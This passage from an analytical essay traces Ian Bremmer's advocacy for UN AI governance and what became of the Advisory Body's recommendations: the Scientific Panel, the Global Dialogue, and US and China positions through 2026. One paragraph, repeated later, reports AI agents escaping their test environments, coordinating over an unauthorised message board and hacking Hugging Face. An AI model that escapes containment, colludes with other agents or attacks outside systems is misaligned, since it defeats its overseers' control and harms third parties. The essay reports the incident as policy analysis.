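"Power grab" is a poor description of a voluntary dialogue, an advisory panel and a small office. Alexander's complaint about the order of events is stronger, although Guterres had always meant the Advisory Body's work to feed into the compact. She gave no examples of ignored feedback. Global Partners Digital, which had coordinated the 2023 complaint about how the UN selected members, was more favourable a year later. Its staff wrote in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that they had welcomed the work as a potentially useful opening for the UN to lead on coordination. They had also supported the members throughout the process, so they were not neutral.

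The worry about China deserves more weight. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes China working with developing countries during the compact negotiations to promote strict sovereignty and state-centred governance. Bremmer and Suleyman had argued that AI governance could not be exclusively state-centred, because governments neither understand nor control the technology. If the UN moved in China's direction, it would be poorly suited to carrying out Bremmer's own idea. But Chatham House links the concern to American withdrawal from international organisations, and staying away from the UN would not reduce China's influence there.

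Bremmer told Guterres in September that the proposals seemed to have "widespread and near universal acceptance", which overstated their support. The US government had responded to the interim report that spring with a paper that Devex's *Biden administration douses U.N.'s AI governance aspirations* presented as a rebuff. Partly because of the AI proposals, according to Alexander, the United States, Japan, Canada, European governments and others then blocked a draft of the compact that would have passed if nobody had objected. Governments still adopted the final compact by consensus two days after the broadcast, but they had accepted a panel and a dialogue in principle, not the whole report.

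### Is AI a positive-sum problem?

Bremmer and Schaake called AI "the rare transnational issue with positive-sum solutions", meaning solutions from which everybody can gain at once. They argued that cutting emissions imposes costs and powerful interests resist it, whereas most governments and companies want AI to spread. At the September panel, Bremmer added that climate talks get stuck on who owes reparations to whom.

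His earlier writing is the best source of objections. In 2023 he and Suleyman wrote that the United States and China both saw AI as a zero-sum game, and that each was trying to deprive the other of what it needed for the next breakthrough. They also thought AI threatened the position of states as the world's main political actors. By October 2024 Bremmer was writing that AI, if shared safely and made to respect international law, should pose no existential threat to governments.

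He had also given two reasons why AI is harder to govern than the climate. The first is that a single defector could cause enormous damage with AI, whereas every country's emission cuts help a little. The second, from Bremmer and Suleyman's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), is that AI governance involves several problems at once, while climate policy has one overriding objective, lowering emissions.

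Alondra Nelson, a scholar who had served with Bremmer on the Advisory Body, offered what she called a "slight push back" at the September panel. She said people in poorer countries did not want to miss out on AI, but were also worried about mining for its minerals, the harm to the environment and the labour that goes into preparing its data. Some people bear these burdens even if the total gain is large. Computing power is also scarce, and the UN report contains a warning against promising access to equipment that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire.

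The claim is much more plausible for some uses of AI than for others. One country's use of AI to diagnose disease takes little from its neighbours, and a shared library of farming data could help many countries at once. The Advisory Body chose to emphasise uses like these. The claim is less plausible for military advantage and leadership in advanced models, where the rivalry has not eased. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, after that summer's international meetings.

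Bremmer could have built a better argument on a point he made in the 2023 video. He noted that the United States, China and Europe work together in financial institutions despite their conflicts, because a collapse would hurt all of them. Rivals can cooperate against a common danger without expecting to share the gains. But this is more an argument for crisis planning and US–China talks, which the Advisory Body did not recommend.

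### Can the UN guarantee an agreement?

Bremmer and Schaake wrote that the UN had both the legitimacy to bring governments together and "the ability to guarantee any resulting agreements". Taken literally, the second claim is wrong. Guterres had told reporters at Davos, with Bremmer among the speakers, that the UN "has no power and no money". Guterres called this an enormous advantage, because an organisation without either has no interests to protect, and said the UN did have legitimacy and some ability to convene. Bremmer made the same admission at the September panel, about three weeks before the article appeared.

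The article's own opening is also evidence against the claim. Bremmer and Schaake began with the Security Council's failure to stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the reversal of progress on development goals.

A charitable reader could take "guarantee" to mean that an agreement made at the UN has the approval of nearly every government, which makes it harder to dismiss as a rich countries' project. The article's next lines support this reading, since they describe the UN's role as "not to compel governance" but to align countries' understanding of AI. But approval is not a guarantee, because countries often break promises they made at the UN.

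Bremmer's own remark at the September panel was a more accurate defence. He said the "sneaky thing about the UN" is that it starts conversations nobody else is having, and those become what people talk about. This describes setting the agenda, which fits an organisation with neither money nor power.

### Bremmer's interests

In all his statements from December 2023 onwards, Bremmer was promoting the work of a group he belonged to. He did some of this through his own outlet, GZERO Media, which generally told its audience about his role. Bremmer opened the Guterres podcast with the words "Full disclosure" and explained his role, and GZERO Media included what it called a "humblebrag and editorial disclosure" in its article on the report. GZERO Media's later article *What the UN sees in AI* was less clear, identifying him as the outlet's founder and the chair of the UN panel without saying that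 he had been a member of the Advisory Body.

Even with the disclosure, the interview did not test the proposals. Bremmer asked Guterres one hard question about AI, which was how an organisation of states could govern a technology that companies control. He did not raise Kerry's case for smaller networks or Alexander's fears about China, and he finished Guterres's points for him several times. Guterres had also appointed Bremmer to the advisory body. The broadcast is good evidence of what both men believed, but it does little to show that they were right.

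Bremmer also has a professional stake in the subject through his consulting firm, Eurasia Group, which presents technoprudentialism as one of its ideas in *The Geopolitics of AI*. His seat at the UN presumably helps the firm's reputation, but that doesn't show that money shaped his views. Suleyman's interest in the 2023 essay was more direct, because he ran an AI company while arguing that AI companies should help to make the rules. He and Bremmer named the company in the text and warned governments not to let the industry capture its regulators.

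## What governments set up, and Bremmer's view in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, governments agreed in principle to the report's first two recommendations, a scientific panel and a dialogue. They settled the details in August 2025, and both were operating by July 2026. Bremmer had argued for both, but he spent much of 2026 warning that hardly anyone was governing AI.

### From the compact to a resolution

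In the Global Digital Compact, governments decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They then negotiated for several more months in New York over how the two would function, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

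The United States let the AI resolution pass, although it could have demanded a vote and voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against.

The negotiators had argued about how close the panel should be to governments. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, described this dispute in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to have loose oversight of the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from technology companies.

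Negotiators also tightened the exclusion of military AI. In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the compact. By the July draft it also covered the panel and the dialogue, and it stayed in the final text. The panel therefore cannot assess states' use of AI in armed conflict, which ranked second among the concerns of the experts the UN surveyed in 2024.

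### How the new bodies compare with the recommendations

| | The report (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's size and term | 30 to 50 members, three to five years at first | 40 members, three years |
| Panel's selection | Mixed nominations, balanced by region and gender | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints |
| Panel's leadership | Steering committee, with no word on who appoints it | Members elect two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
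| Conflicts of interest | No rule | Full disclosure, kept up to date |
| Panel's output | Annual report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | Annual report, and thematic briefs as needed |
| Dialogue's frequency | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Dialogue's location | New York, Geneva and the Global South | Geneva and New York in turn |
| Sharing of AI incidents | Voluntary | No provision |

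The panel is close to what the Advisory Body proposed, with stronger safeguards in some respects. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The disclosure rule fills one of the more obvious gaps in the Advisory Body's report, but a member who discloses a conflict can still serve. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

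The resolution still leaves the panel without access to company secrets. The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse "existing research", and it has no right to demand anything from an AI developer. Its annual report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it.

Governments cut the dialogue back much more. It meets half as often as the Advisory Body wanted, and never in the Global South, although the assembly encouraged donors to help people from developing countries with travel. The co-chairs of each dialogue write a summary. The co-chairs of the second must also hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, the assembly may decide whether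 to continue either body's terms.

### The vote on the panel's members

Guterres chose his list of 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, he said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. This time the United States asked for a vote. The assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, for three years from 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

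Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. This was a sensible request because the resolution has no such rules. Oweke wrote that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states sets the rules.

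### What the panel has published

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had published a preliminary report by 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations (2026) described the report as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

The panel's central argument is that governments need evidence before they regulate AI, yet may lose their chance to act while they wait for it to become clear. Tanner and colleagues picked out several of the findings:

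- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.
- The length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.
- Chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users has links to severe mental health harms.
- Poorer countries lack the capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as access to it.

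The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's standing with governments that disagree, but it leaves the hardest step to a dialogue that meets for two days a year.

Four months is very little time for a global assessment, and working that quickly limits review. Oweke noted that IPCC assessments take six or seven years partly because so many people review the drafts, and that the AI panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues published a blunter criticism in Tech Policy Press, titled "The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence", which Tanner and colleagues cite.

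The best evidence of the panel's speed is a brief it published in September 2026 on an incident that July. AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief was out by the time the General Assembly opened, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It was not one of the three briefs the panel had planned in July, which covered the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance tools. An IPCC-style process could not have responded in two months. The brief is close to the ad hoc reporting the Advisory Body wanted, though the resolution does not use that term.

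### The first Global Dialogue

After a launch meeting in New York in September 2025, the first full dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Ministers and others discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, human rights and oversight.

Sources disagree about attendance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

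Even the lower figure shows a change in who attends. Assuming that all 163 delegations in Geneva came from UN members, at least 88 were from the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body examined, since only 75 members had joined any. Attending a two-day meeting is much less than shaping the rules, but it is more than most of these governments had been able to do in the G7 or the OECD.

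The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs' 18-page summary, released on 8 September, is not binding and covers both priorities, along with human rights and the protection of children.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the equal participation of every country makes the dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The next dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test because its co-chairs have to look for agreement on priorities. At a policy forum that Tanner and colleagues convened in July, several participants considered the Geneva meeting a qualified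 success, while others found it abstract. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing institutions instead of designing new ones. This is close to the networks Kerry had preferred to the Advisory Body's plan in 2024.

### The United States and China

The United States objects to the UN's involvement itself. At the Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international organisations to take "centralized control" of AI or to govern it globally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated this at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

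In the debate on the panel's members, the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

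The word "dictate" is hard to reconcile with a resolution that forbids the panel to prescribe anything. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains the administration's broader reasons, which are easier to understand. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration argued that international efforts tend to promote burdensome regulation and are open to growing Chinese influence, and it preferred to set standards by exporting American technology.

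At the new forum in Geneva, a White House adviser sent by the United States spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth. At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, Kratsios said that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. His objection was somewhat narrower than his total rejection a year earlier, since he accepted that there would be a dialogue.

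China voted for the panel. Its delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, according to the United Nations meeting summary. In the same debate, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates alongside China, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include those countries fairly.

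China is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization. By July 2026, 29 countries had agreed to establish it. Participants in the July forum noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and thought it was more for show than a source of clear commitments. Still, it gives China an alternative if the UN's bodies disappoint it. The United States has its own alternative in Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on supply chains for chips and AI.

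### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What governments did in resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Created it, with 40 members |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Created it, to meet once a year instead of twice |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Did not create it, but put compatibility between countries' approaches on the dialogue's agenda |
| 4. Capacity development network | Did not create it, but encouraged UN agencies to help with existing resources |
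| 5. Global fund for AI | Did not create it, but invited donations for the panel and dialogue |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Did not create it, but put open data on the dialogue's agenda |
| 7. AI office | Did not create it; existing UN staff support both bodies |

The table covers only this resolution, and other parts of the UN can work on standards, training, funding or data without it. Even so, governments formally adopted the two cheapest proposals. The fund and the training network would have done the most to build capacity, which governments ranked first in the consultations.

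The AI office faced a different problem. According to Oweke, UN agencies were competing for shrinking donations and lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates. The Advisory Body had wanted an office partly to coordinate a group of these agencies. Governments were unwilling to give the work to the UN's existing digital technology office, and spread it across that group instead.

Guterres has since asked for much more than the report did. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to see it through. The May dialogue is an obvious place to discuss the framework, but the American position makes agreement by late 2027 unlikely.

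### Bremmer in 2026

Bremmer's comments in 2026 were mostly about the two most powerful countries, the United States and China. At the Munich Security Conference in February, he said there was "literally zero trust" between them on AI. GZERO Media (2026) published the clip on 15 February, three days after the panel's term began. He had been much more hopeful in a 2024 article, where he described AI as one of the few problems with solutions that could benefit everyone, although he was writing then about the whole world rather than two rivals.

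At a US–Canada summit that his firm co-hosted in Toronto in June, Bremmer questioned whether rivalry between great powers defines today's world order, according to GZERO Media (2026). He also called AI the biggest opportunity he had seen in his lifetime, and said of its governance, "that is not sustainable". According to a GZERO Media summary, he described a few technology companies as "functional sovereigns" in their own ecosystems. This is nearly the same "technopolar" argument he made in his 2023 essay with Suleyman.

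In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (August 2026), Bremmer called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubted that it was wise to make countries choose between American and Chinese technology. He argued that many governments were already wary of depending on the United States and that President Trump's policies might not last.

Two weeks later, in GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), Bremmer discussed why almost nobody was governing AI. He used the attack on Hugging Face as an example of an AI system causing harm by pursuing a single goal. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, and Bill Gates, had asked Washington to slow the technology's development. Bremmer said he was "increasingly convinced that they are right", though he added that this did not make a slowdown likely. He had gone further than in 2023, when he and Suleyman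 treated a pause as unrealistic.

Even so, Bremmer was not simply a pessimist. On 14 September, he argued in GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026) that the risks dominating the headlines might not be the ones worth worrying about. Two days later, *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (Bremmer, 2026) discussed the recent wave of doomsday rhetoric.

Guterres returned to Bremmer's programme on 27 September. He called AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity and warned that an unchecked race between the United States and China would end in catastrophe, according to GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026). The next day, in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), Bremmer explained why the two countries seemed to be heading for confrontation instead of cooperation.

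Events were slightly more encouraging than that. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, reviewing the same weeks at the UN, described "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Such a deal resembles the early contact between officials that Bremmer had hoped for in 2023, though it is far from the monitored limits he and Suleyman proposed. By November his programme was discussing the obstacles again. In GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), his guest Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that stronger regulation was urgent and that the race with China made it harder to slow down.

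GZERO Media does not mention the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI or the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in its summaries of these appearances. The summaries are only a few lines long, so Bremmer may well have discussed both on air, most likely with Guterres. His complaint that almost nobody governs AI is also consistent with the existence of both bodies, because neither can make or enforce rules. Governments had been unwilling in 2024 to approve most of what he found missing in 2026.
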